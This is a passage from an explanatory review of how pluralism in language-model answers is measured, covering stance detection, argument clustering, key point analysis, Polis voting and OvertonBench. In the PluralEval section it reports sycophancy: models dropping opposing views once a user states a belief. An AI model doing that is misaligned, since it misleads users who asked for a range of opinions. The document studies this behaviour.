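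*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports how well people and current models agreed when rating the same 200 responses written by language models. On average, two people placed a response on the same side of neutral 75.9% of the time. The median human rating and the median rating from a panel of models were on the same side 80.5% of the time. Medians are less noisy than individual ratings, so the higher figure does not show that the models were better than people. The models were about as consistent with one another (a correlation of 0.79) as the people were (0.77).

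*Beyond Polarization* (2026) tested whether a model could stand in for a human rater. Four people rated 40 statements, and the researchers compared each person's ratings, and the model's, with the average of the other three people's. The model was closer in 22.5% of comparisons and the person in 6.2%, with the rest tied. This is good evidence that the model can identify the typical reading of a statement, but the comparison does not test whether it would detect a reading that only one rater in four holds.

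Errors that affect one side more than the other are a greater threat to a pluralism score. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) used embeddings to score how strongly messages expressed agreement that human activity causes climate change. The scores were accurate for messages of strong agreement but noisier for sceptical ones. An evaluator who relied on them might miss a sceptical view that a response included.

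### Counting responses that give both sides

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) is the best-known pluralism study based on stance. Earlier research had found that alignment makes a model's responses less varied, and Lake and colleagues wanted to know whether it also makes viewpoints disappear.

The study used 434 contested yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Pluto a planet?", and collected five responses to each question from three versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. These were the base model before alignment, the aligned chat model, and the base model with a few example answers in its instructions. GPT-4 labelled every response "yes", "no", "both" (it gave information from both perspectives) or "other" (it was off topic or did not answer).

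Lake and colleagues measured variety among the five responses by *entropy*. If *p<sub>s</sub>* is the share of responses with label *s*, then

$$H = -\sum_s p_s \ln p_s$$

Entropy is zero if all five responses have the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. It has to be read alongside the labels, as two invented sets of responses show.

| Five responses to one question | Entropy | Responses that give both sides |
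|---|---|---|
| Three "yes", two "no" | 0.67 | 0 |
| Five "both" | 0 | 5 |

A user who asks once gets only one side from the first model and both sides from the second, even though the second model's responses don't vary from one to the next.

The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no", while most of the chat model's responses were "both". The chat model's stance also varied less across the five responses. Average vocabulary overlap between responses to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, and average response length rose from 37 to 412 words. Lake and colleagues concluded that alignment had reduced distributional pluralism but increased Overton pluralism, because one long response now contained information that had been spread over several short ones.

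A separate test on 50 open-ended questions checked for content that the base model gave and the chat model left out. GPT-4 rated most of the responses with such content as unhelpful, which supports the view that alignment had mainly removed poor material. But GPT-4 is itself an aligned model, so it may undervalue the kinds of answers that alignment discourages.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that the binary questions are "unrealistic and unsuitable for benchmarking". Most political questions have more than two reasonable answers, and some questions in the set concern definitions or physics, where giving both sides is not obviously desirable. The "both" label can also cover answers that mostly favor one side. The chat model's answer about Pluto mainly explains why it is not a planet, then notes that some people still think it should be, so a judge could reasonably label the answer "no"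 or "both".

The objection is stronger against using the test to rank models than against Lake and colleagues' comparison. They compared versions of one model on the same questions, and tracking two sides is enough to show that variety once found across responses now appears within single responses. But the labels cannot show whether less common reasons survived, because a response needs only one argument on each side to be labeled "both".

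If the reference set contains only "for" and "against", coverage for a question can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If two models routinely mention both sides, each scores 1, and the test can't be used to distinguish them.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) keeps the two sides but also lists the values that favour each choice in a clinical dilemma, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient. It gives both choices equal weight however many values each has, so the side with the longer list doesn't dominate the score. On the car question, a response with all four arguments for a ban and none of the three against it would score (4/4 + 0/3)/2 = 0.5 under this weighting, compared with 4/7 ≈ 0.57 if every argument counted equally.

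Models averaged 0.86 on this measure, while the models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on theirs. The psychiatric case has only two values on each side, and a model gets credit for mentioning them, whereas Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people whether a response represented their own view. The gap is therefore not evidence that models are more pluralistic about medicine.

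### Another target, another count

A stance label describes a text's relation to a target, so changing the target can change the label. In an example from Mohammad and colleagues, a tweet saying that pregnant women have rights too is for "legalization of abortion" but against the "pro-life movement". Changing the target can also change how many perspectives a set of texts contains, as these four invented comments show.

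| Comment | A ban this year | A ban at some point | The buses are good enough | Shops need drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban cars this year. The buses are good enough." | For | For | For | Neither |
| "Don't ban cars until the buses improve. Then do it." | Against | For | Against | Neither |
| "Never ban cars. The buses are hopeless and shops need drivers." | Against | Against | Against | For |
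| "Never ban cars. The buses are fine, but shops need drivers." | Against | Against | For | For |

If the target is "a ban this year", stance detection counts two perspectives and groups the conditional supporter with the opponents. If the target is "a ban at some point", it still counts two, but the conditional supporter is grouped with the supporters. If the target is "shops need drivers", it counts only one, because nobody argues the opposite.

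Using several targets recovers differences that each one misses alone. The first two targets separate three positions (ban now, ban later and never ban), and adding the target about buses separates all four comments. With three labels each, *k* targets allow 3<sup>*k*</sup> combinations, or 27 for three targets, though some are contradictory, such as favoring both a ban this year and no ban ever.

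Combinations of stances are hard to compare when a comment doesn't mention one of the topics. Someone who writes only "Ban cars this year" gets "neither" on the buses, so the combination differs from the first comment's. Counting it as a new perspective would be oversplitting, since the only difference may be that the author didn't mention buses. But the comment is equally compatible with "Ban cars this year, even though the buses are hopeless", so merging it with the first comment would be a guess.

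Someone also has to choose the targets. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), for example, studies how to generate targets automatically and handle several at once. If the targets include claims such as "a ban would clean the air" and "a ban would save pedestrians' lives", stance detection can distinguish reasons as well as sides.

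## How does argument mining group reasons into distinct points?

Stance detection can distinguish reasons only if someone has already listed them as targets. *Argument mining*, the automatic extraction of arguments from text, can produce this list. A typical program finds the arguments, scores how similar they are, groups the similar ones and names each group.

### Finding, comparing and naming arguments

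The program first separates arguments from greetings, jokes and plain information, then cuts the arguments into units. A concession such as "A ban might hurt shops, but the air would be cleaner" contains two claims, but the writer relies only on the second. If the program treats both as the writer's reasons, it adds a supporter of the ban to the count for S5 (shops lose customers). Current models often misclassify concessions, according to *PERSPECTRA*.

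Next, the program scores pairs of units for similarity. With 200 units, there are 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs. Embeddings reduce the computation needed, because the program computes one per unit and then compares lists of numbers. A model that processes both texts together can detect subtler differences, but it has to run once for every pair.

After grouping the units, the program must name each group. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 method in which a language model writes a new sentence for each group, and a 2024 method that selects the group's most representative argument.

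### Three ways to set the number of groups

*K-means* requires the evaluator to choose the number of groups, *k*, in advance. The program places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each statement to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its statements. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

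Here *C<sub>j</sub>* is a group, *μ<sub>j</sub>* is its centre, and the total is the sum of the squared distances between statements and their groups' centres. The smallest achievable total never rises as *k* grows, and it reaches zero when every statement has its own group, so we can't tell which *k* is right from the total alone.

K-means works well when the exact number of groups is unimportant. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, used it to pick a varied sample of arguments for human raters. They set the number of groups, *k*, to 8 because each topic had roughly eight to ten main points. In a pluralism score, a fixed *k* would give every question the same number of perspectives, however divided people are.

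*Agglomerative clustering* starts with every statement in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It stops when no pair of groups reaches a similarity threshold, so the threshold controls granularity. Suppose a program compares five statements. It gives "The air gets cleaner" and "The air gets no cleaner" a similarity of 0.90. "Emissions fall" scores 0.70 with the first of these and 0.60 with the second. "Shops lose customers" and "Commuters without public transport lose out" score 0.50, and every other pair scores 0.20. If the similarity of two groups is the average over their pairs of statements, the thresholds give these results:

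| Threshold | Groups | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Every statement on its own | 5 |
| 0.80 | Both air statements; emissions; shops; commuters | 4 |
| 0.60 | Both air statements and emissions; shops; commuters | 3 |
| 0.40 | Both air statements and emissions; shops and commuters | 2 |

*HDBSCAN*, a density-based method, finds regions where many embeddings lie close together, separated by emptier ones. Its main setting is the minimum cluster size. The program builds a tree of possible groups, ignores branches with fewer statements than the minimum, and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of densities. It labels the remaining statements "noise". A second setting, the number of close neighbours a statement needs to count as part of a dense region, affects how many statements are labelled noise.

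The noise label is useful for off-topic remarks, but it can also be applied to rare perspectives. If 2% of comments mention disabled access, a sample of 200 will contain about four, which is too few to form a group if the minimum is five. A sample of 1,000 will contain about 20, which may be enough. Collecting more comments can therefore raise the number of perspectives counted, even if opinion has not changed. Agglomerative clustering would keep an isolated objection as its own group, but it would do the same with every rewording it failed to merge.

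### Why opposed claims end up together

In the example, the opposed statements "The air gets cleaner" and "The air gets no cleaner" are the most similar pair, so they merge first. Any threshold that groups "The air gets cleaner" with "Emissions fall" therefore also includes "The air gets no cleaner".

Real embeddings often behave this way, as Hoche and colleagues showed in a test with contradictory answers. Models learn embeddings largely from the contexts in which words and sentences appear, and people who disagree about air quality use the same vocabulary in the same discussions. Their statements therefore end up in one group that shares a topic, air quality, but not a perspective.

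The usual solution is to sort statements by stance and then cluster each side separately. This puts the two claims about air in separate clusters, but any mistakes in the stance labels carry over into the clusters. Conditional positions such as S8 (ban cars only once public transport is good enough) also need a third group.

### Key point analysis

*Key point analysis* summarises the arguments on each side of a topic as a list of short sentences, called *key points*, and counts how many arguments match each one. Each key point states a reason that a group of arguments shares. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues at IBM Research introduced the task in *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), using 7,000 arguments that crowd workers had written on 28 controversial topics.

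They first tried headlines from a debate website as key points, but the headlines varied too much in how specific they were and matched too few of the arguments. So a professional debater instead spent up to ten minutes per side listing points without seeing the arguments, merged related ones and kept at most seven. Eight crowd workers then read each argument and ticked every key point it expressed. An argument counted as matching a key point if at least 60% of the workers ticked that point.

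| Result | Share of arguments |
|---|---|
| One key point | 67.5% |
| Several key points | 5.0% |
| No key point | 4.7% |
| No clear result | 22.8% |

The points one expert predicted covered 72.5% of the arguments. But for more than a fifth of the arguments, the workers could not agree on a match. For example, one argument was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push their agenda on their children. Some workers matched it to a point about regulation and others to a point about parents' lack of qualifications, but neither point got 60% of the workers' votes.

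The workers agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected agreement score) of 0.44. A second expert later labelled 100 arguments and reached a kappa of 0.82 with the final labels. This second score overstates agreement because it covers only the clearer cases. The researchers had already removed every pair of argument and key point that more than 15% but fewer than 60% of the workers ticked.

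A key point's weight is its number of matches. In a sample summary, the four points in favour of banning homeschooling have 61, 20, 15 and 9 matches. The point with the most matches is that mainstream schools are essential for social skills. A response that gave only this reason would have a coverage of 1/4 for that side, but a weighted coverage of 61/105, or 0.58.

The final dataset, ArgKP, also leaves out the 135 of 378 key points that had fewer than three matching arguments. Each side had about 117 arguments, so a point had to match roughly 2.5% of them to stay. This makes sense for summarizing the main arguments, but an evaluator who used the list as a reference set would miss many of the rarer reasons.

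#### Selecting key points automatically

Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, replaced the expert with a program that chooses key points from the comments. It starts with short, well-written sentences as candidates and uses a model trained on ArgKP to score how well each candidate matches each comment. It assigns a comment to its highest-scoring candidate if the score exceeds a threshold. The program then ranks the candidates by their number of matches and works down the list, removing any candidate that matches a higher-ranked one too closely. Finally, it reassigns the removed candidates and their comments to the remaining points.

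The threshold controls granularity because it determines both which comments match and which candidates count as duplicates. The researchers used 0.856 for broad debate topics, a value that had given the best results on a separate set of arguments. When they tried it on product reviews, which covered narrow topics such as the battery life of a music player, about 90% of the comments on most topics fell under a single key point. They then tried several values by hand, looked at the output, and chose 0.999. The same software can therefore group the same reviews into one perspective or several, depending on the threshold.

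When an existing sentence is used to name a group of comments, its incidental details also become part of the name. In a survey of residents of Austin, Texas, the largest key point was "Consider a monorail system to help traffic congestion", which covered 9% of comments. The comments that matched it best complained about traffic but did not mention a monorail. If this key point were in a reference set, a response that discussed congestion without proposing a monorail would score lower.

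Opposed claims were also a problem in the reviews, where the most common matching error was pairing a comment with a key point of opposite polarity, such as praise with a complaint. In ArgKP, arguments and key points are always on the same side, so the model was not trained to tell opposed claims apart. A trained matcher is therefore not necessarily more reliable than embeddings.

The study's main metrics are precision and coverage. Precision is the share of matched comments that human judges consider correctly matched. Coverage is the share of all comments that the program matches, so it doesn't measure how many perspectives the program finds. Raising the threshold for a match usually increases precision but lowers coverage.

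| Comments matched | Debates, 5 key points per side | Debates, 10 key points per side | Austin survey, 20 key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.763 |
| 80% | 0.854 | 0.883 | 0.638 |
| 100% | 0.752 | 0.792 | 0.514 |

Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues argue that imprecise counts are still useful, because if 10% of comments match a key point and half of these matches are correct, at least 5% of people made the point. The 5% is a valid minimum, but the true share could be much higher, because other comments that made the point may have been matched to a different key point or to none.

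They also compared 70 automatic key points with points written by an expert. Precision was similar when the program had to match every comment (0.696 for the automatic points and 0.708 for the expert's). But only 10 automatic points were essentially the same as one of the expert's, while 32 were related, 16 were connected but different in essence, and 12 were unrelated. The expert's points also tended to be more abstract, so one of them sometimes corresponded to several automatic ones. A response's coverage score can evidently depend on which list is used, even when both summarise the debate about equally well.

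#### How to score a list of key points

*Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task* (Friedman, Dankin and colleagues, 2021) describes how a competition among 17 teams was scored. In one track, the organisers supplied the key points, and programs only had to match arguments to them. Programs ranked their matches by confidence and were scored on average precision, which is higher when correct matches rank above wrong ones. The organisers calculated the score twice, once counting pairs with undecided human labels as wrong (strict) and once as right (relaxed). The choice of rule also affected coverage, as 69% of arguments in the test data had a matching key point under the strict rule and 91% under the relaxed one.

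The other track required programs to produce the key points as well. Matching scores alone would have rewarded vague lists. "A ban has drawbacks" matches every objection to a car ban, so a list with five versions of it would score well. Judges therefore also compared pairs of lists, choosing which was less redundant and which had the more central points. IBM's 2020 method clearly beat all the submitted programs.

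Researchers have also scored lists of key points by their word overlap with human-written ones, using a family of metrics called ROUGE. "Shops lose customers" shares two of its three words with its opposite, "Shops gain customers", but none with "Retailers' takings fall", which makes a similar point. Khosravani, Huang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Enhancing Argument Summarization*, found that ROUGE could not distinguish good key points from bad ones. They proposed a metric that checks how many of the reference key points the generated list covers, so its reliability is limited by the quality of the reference list.

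### Are the reference key points any good?

Most research on key point analysis still relied on ArgKP21, the dataset from the 2021 competition, according to *ArgCMV* (2025). In August 2026, Shi and Cocarascu reported serious faults in ArgKP21. They argue that key point analysis requires *structure recovery*, meaning that a program should find coherent groups of arguments, name each group, leave out no major idea and estimate how common each one is. To build ArgKP21, crowd workers matched arguments to existing key points one pair at a time, so nobody checked whether the arguments under a key point belonged together.

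People assessed the test set's three topics. Under the same instructions, they also assessed key points from Qwen3-235B, a language model with no special training for the task.

| Measure | ArgKP21 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matched arguments that really express the key point's reasoning | 0.683 | 0.857 |
| Average quality of key points (1 to 4) | 3.45 | 3.73 |
| Share of key points left after removing duplicates | 0.525 | 0.952 |

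For one topic, annotators also re-examined arguments that ArgKP21 listed as matching no key point. They agreed that no key point matched for only 34% of these arguments and found a suitable one for the rest.

If these judgements are right, a better list than the reference exists, and comparison with the reference can mislead. No program can score higher than an exact copy of the reference, and a program that produces the better list will lose marks wherever it differs from the reference.

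The evidence of incoherent groups is fairly strong, though only one annotator assessed each topic. The finding about unmatched arguments is weaker because one person made each decision, while the original labels required 60% agreement among several people. That stricter rule may explain part of the difference.

The duplicates are more debatable. An annotator reduced five key points on mandatory child vaccination to two, "Child vaccination saves lives" and "Children should not suffer from preventable diseases". This left out the point that vaccination is necessary to protect others. That is a separate reason, and arguably the main one for making vaccination compulsory, since someone can believe that vaccines save lives and still leave the choice to parents. Some of what the study counts as redundancy is therefore a preference for broader categories.

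#### A benchmark with regrouped arguments

Shi and Cocarascu built a replacement, ArgKP-X, from the same three topics. They drew five random samples of arguments per topic and had Qwen3-235B group the arguments in each sample and name the groups. Annotators removed arguments that did not fit their group, then tried to place the ones left over. The first author reviewed any that were still unplaced and could create new key points. On average, each of the 15 samples contains 39.3 arguments, 8.3 key points and 0.93 unmatched arguments. Groups contain 1 to 12 arguments, with an average of 4.66.

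People rated the ArgKP-X and original groupings of the same arguments from 1 to 5. ArgKP-X averaged 4.73 against 3.00 for grouping, 4.60 against 3.07 for the quality of key points, and 4.80 against 2.60 for coverage. Raters preferred it in all 15 samples, as did two language model judges. The comparison somewhat favours ArgKP-X because its key points were written for these small samples, while the original ones were written to cover all of a topic's arguments.

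The results show that ArgKP-X groups arguments more coherently, but they don't show that debates naturally contain about eight points. The prompt instructed the model to produce roughly three to five key points per side, and the final averages were 4.20 points for and 4.13 against. The model and the first author could add more, but the annotators could not merge or split groups. The prompt probably determined the number of points in ArgKP-X, as the similarity threshold did in the earlier program.

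The samples also show that a list of points depends on whose arguments it includes. Two samples on whether governments should regulate social media both produced points about free expression and harmful content. One also emphasised the platforms' influence on society and their accountability, while the other emphasised crime prevention and data protection. An evaluator who used only one sample as the reference set would miss reasons people gave in the other.

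### PluralEval: from Reddit threads to coverage scores

Mundada and colleagues apply a similar pipeline directly to pluralism. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 Reddit threads from forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. PluralEval splits the comments in a thread into separate claims, clusters the claims and summarizes each cluster. These summaries form the reference set, and a language model judges which of them a response entails.

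PluralEval's list comes from what people said in a discussion, unlike the list of values in *Modular Pluralism*, so it can include reasons a researcher would not have thought of. It also reflects the forum's biases. One reviewer noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

The wording of a cluster's summary affects how easily a response can entail it. Suppose a cluster contains S6 (a ban cuts disabled people off) and S7 (commuters without public transport lose out). A response that mentions only one of these groups matches the cluster if the summary is "A ban shuts some people out", but not if it is "A ban harms disabled people and commuters", because the response would have to mention both groups to entail that summary.

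#### What happens when a user states a belief

To measure coverage, Mundada and colleagues ask a model for a specified number of possible opinions on a situation, such as ten, in a single response rather than pooling separate samples. They then repeat the request, adding a statement of what the user believes.

Coverage falls once the model is given the user's belief, mainly because the response leaves out opposing views. The researchers attribute this to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test used only threads with enough contradictory opinions to measure suppression, so it does not show much about questions on which most people agree. The finding is still troubling because the user explicitly asked for a range of opinions, which a one-sided answer does not provide.

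In a separate experiment, models picked which of two opinions was more popular on Reddit. On the forum about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77.4% of the time without a stated belief and 71.2% with one. These figures measure judgements of popularity, not coverage.

The popularity scores depend on how PluralEval splits and groups comments. Each claim receives all the votes of the comment it came from, and a cluster's score is the sum of its claims' votes. If a comment with 100 votes yields two claims in the same cluster, the cluster gains 200 votes. Merging two clusters also adds their votes, which can make a broad opinion look more popular than a narrow one that people like better.

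Mundada and colleagues say that preference alignment, which trains a model on people's choices between responses, makes sycophancy worse. A reviewer suggested comparing models before and after this training. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but left it for future work, so their experiments show that aligned models are sycophantic but not that alignment is the cause.

#### Do the scores measure what people would call pluralism?

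Reviewers asked for evidence that the entailment judge was reliable, and Mundada and colleagues responded with their check on 100 pairs, half of which the judge had accepted as matches. The judge disagreed with people on 20 pairs. If it accepted 15 of those when people rejected them, 30% of its accepted matches (15 of 50) were wrong.

Even if the judge is equally lenient to every model, it shrinks the differences between them. Let *c* be a response's true coverage, *f* the share of missing perspectives that the judge wrongly accepts, and *m* the share of expressed perspectives that it overlooks. On average,

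$$\text{Measured coverage} = c(1 - m) + (1 - c)f$$

If *f* is 0.25 and *m* is 0, a model with a true coverage of 0.20 scores 0.40, and one with a true coverage of 0.60 scores 0.70. The models are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them falls from 0.40 to 0.30. The less pluralistic model gains more because it has more missing perspectives that the judge can accept by mistake.

A reviewer also asked whether people would find responses with higher PluralEval scores more pluralistic. The area chair, who summarised the reviews, suggested a small human study. Mundada and colleagues replied that PluralEval uses standard measures and that people had already checked its clusters. They added that raters could not judge coverage properly without knowing all the opinions in the crowd, and they left a direct test for future work.

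The practical difficulty is real, but the reply does not answer the question, because standard formulas can still give misleading scores if the reference set is poor. Showing raters the cluster summaries would make their task manageable, but they would have to accept PluralEval's list of perspectives, so this would test only the matching. Poole-Dayan and colleagues instead ask each person only whether a response represents their own view, and then group the participants rather than the texts.

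## Can people's own votes mark the boundaries between viewpoints?

An evaluator who groups people instead of texts does not have to decide whether two statements mean the same thing. Participants vote on one another's statements, a program groups people who vote alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. This reverses the "same supporters" criterion by treating two people as holding the same viewpoint if they accept the same statements.

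### How Polis turns votes into groups

The best-known system of this kind is Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations that dates from 2012. An organizer poses a question and usually supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time, vote agree, disagree or pass, and can add statements of their own.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the calculation. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, with agree recorded as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the program fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, then maps the remaining participants along the two directions in which votes vary most. It uses k-means to divide them into two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number of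 groups with the highest *silhouette score*.

The silhouette score compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the next one. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s average distance from the other members of their group, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is their average distance from the members of the nearest other group, then

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The score for the whole grouping is the average of all participants' scores. It is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap. By convention, a participant alone in a group gets 0.

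Suppose six residents vote on four of the statements about cars.

| Residents | Cleaner air (S1) | Fewer deaths (S3) | Shops lose customers (S5) | Disabled people cut off (S6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| C | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| D and E | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| F | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |

If the distance between two residents is the number of statements on which they differ, splitting them into two groups (A, B and C against D, E and F) gives a silhouette score of 0.81. Putting C in a separate group lowers the score to 0.72, and separating F as well lowers it to 0.67, so the program would report two viewpoints. But a city official designing permits for disabled drivers would want to count C separately from A and B. The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are, which doesn't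 necessarily reflect whether a difference matters.

The result also depends on which statements people can vote on. Without S6, C's votes would be identical to A's and B's. In a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan, participants submitted nearly 200 statements, and moderators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or already covered, leaving 98. The 1,238 participants who had voted often enough formed two groups, one for Uber and one against it. This division is a very broad summary, since the two-dimensional map captured only about 28% of the variation in votes.

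Polis also limits the number of groups. It cannot report fewer than two, even if everyone broadly agrees, or more than five. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis consultations, most of which had more than 100 participants. Of the 114 with a recorded number of groups, 85 (75%) had two. A Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation, described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), had five, the maximum.

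Polis updates the groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched in only 70 of 112 consultations, with more groups in 33 and fewer in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better, but a finding that "the public split into two groups" evidently depends on how the software works as well as on how people voted.

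### Why group people instead of texts?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned to voting after trying to group texts. They first planned to have a language model list the perspectives on each question and to use entailment to check which ones a response contained. But entailment worked badly on long texts and on sentences that made several claims. They considered splitting every sentence into single claims but decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

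They argue that groups based on votes reflect how people understand each other's views. An embedding or a language model would instead determine which differences matter, and might add known biases to the evaluation. Small and colleagues make a related argument about surveys, where the researcher's questions determine which differences of opinion can appear. In Polis, participants can raise differences that the researcher did not think of.

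Votes do avoid some problems with comparing text. Opposed claims can have similar embeddings, but hardly anyone would agree with both. Votes also work in any language, because the program doesn't use the statements' wording.

The argument from fairness has limits. People supply the votes, but an algorithm still decides where one group ends and the next begins. Some of the votes also concern machine-written opinions, because in OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, a language model wrote eight opening statements for each of 45 questions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) applies OvertonBench's clustering to simulated lawmakers. The voters there are language models, so the argument that people define the viewpoints does not apply.

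*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) groups people by the values that could explain their judgements, instead of by their votes. These groups predicted people's judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups, which is a good reason not to use age or ethnicity as a substitute for viewpoint. However, the researcher still has to choose the number of groups in advance.

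### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented OvertonBench at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. Fifteen of OvertonBench's 60 questions concern American politics and come from Model Slant, a study of political bias in language models. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people put to language models, such as "Should children look after parents in their old age?"

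Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. For each question, participants wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They then read responses from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other people.

The clustering is a variant of k-means that adjusts the number of groups as it runs. It creates a new group when someone is too far from every group's centre, and merges groups that are very similar. It compares people only on statements that both have voted on, rather than filling in missing votes. The researchers tried 54 combinations of settings for each question, running each from five random starting points, and kept the result with the highest silhouette score.

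A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, or "mostly represented". This is stricter than the paper's formal definition, which requires only that a majority of those who hold the view feel represented. If a group's ratings are 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, three of the five people feel represented, but the average is 3.4, so the response does not count as covering their view. If fewer than half of a group give a 4 or 5, the average is always below 4, even if all of those people give a 5 and everyone else gives a 3.

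A model's score is its average coverage. The scores below are adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted by group size | Model Slant | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
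| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Seven of the eight have similar scores on the full set, and only Gemma's unweighted score differs significantly from the average. If a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.69. So nearly a third of the groups, on average, did not feel mostly represented by any model.

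The models often missed the most common view as well. Satisfying only the largest group on every question would give a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher.

The ranking also changes with the question set. DeepSeek V3 came last on Model Slant and first on PRISM, while o4-mini came first on Model Slant and second to last on PRISM. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that no model is the most pluralistic on every subject. The overall ranking mostly reflects PRISM, which supplied three quarters of the questions.

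### Can a language model replace the raters?

Any new model would need another large survey, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the human ratings. For each prediction, Gemini saw what the participant had written and how they had rated the other seven responses to the question. On the Model Slant questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 points from using the average of the participant's other seven ratings.

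To test whether the predictions gave the right scores for models, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with predicted ones and recalculated the ranking. Over the eight models, the rank correlation with the human results averaged 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was likely to be high anyway, because seven of the eight models kept their human ratings in every test, so most of the ranking could hardly change.

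Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores is a harder test, and the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Most of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini predicted the highest score for it, 0.329, but its human score was the second lowest, 0.226. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68.

The original test suits a developer who wants to place one new model among others that people have already rated, but it does not justify ranking several new models against each other. Gemini alone scored three later models on the Model Slant questions, giving 0.348 to Grok-4, 0.327 to GPT-5.1 and 0.188 to Gemini 3 Pro. For the original eight models, the predicted scores were off by 0.046 on average, more than twice the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5.1.

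### How many viewpoints does each question have?

The clustering found an average of 7.1 groups per PRISM question and 9.6 per Model Slant question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues link the higher PRISM scores to the smaller number of groups. A response that satisfies two groups scores higher when there are seven groups than when there are ten.

But the number of groups explains little of the variation in coverage between questions. Its correlation with coverage averages −0.17 across the models. The models' average coverage was 0.46 on defunding the police, which had 17 groups, and 0.17 on trans rights, which had three. The higher PRISM scores may be due more to the subject matter, since people may feel represented more easily by an answer about parenting than by one about immigration.

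The number of groups on Model Slant questions ranged from three on trans rights to 19 on firing government workers. With about 60 participants, 19 groups average only about three members each. Some groups could have just one member, because the researchers tried minimum sizes of one, three and five and used the silhouette score to choose among them for each question.

Small groups can have a large effect on coverage, as the published results for three questions show.

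| Question | Model | Groups covered | Share of participants in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia as an ally | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 of 8 | 6.8% |
| Russia as an ally | Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 8 | 86.4% |
| Gay conversion therapy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 82.0% |
| Gay conversion therapy | o4-mini | 5 of 13 | 86.9% |
| Trans rights | GPT-4.1 | 1 of 3 | 17.2% |
| Trans rights | Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 3 | 81.0% |

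On the Russia question, the four groups that Claude covered contained 6.8% of about 60 participants, or four people, so each group had a single member. Claude still had the same coverage as Llama 4 Maverick, which satisfied groups containing most of the participants. On conversion therapy, o4-mini had two and a half times Claude's coverage, although the groups it covered contained only about three more people.

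A question about carbon emissions shows how one extra group changes a coverage score. A poster by Poole-Dayan and colleagues lists three groups, with 49, 3 and 8 members. The model o4-mini satisfies only the largest, so its coverage is 0.33. The paper lists four groups for the same question and a coverage of 0.25. Its percentages imply that the fourth group has one member, so counting that person as a separate viewpoint cuts the response's score by a quarter.

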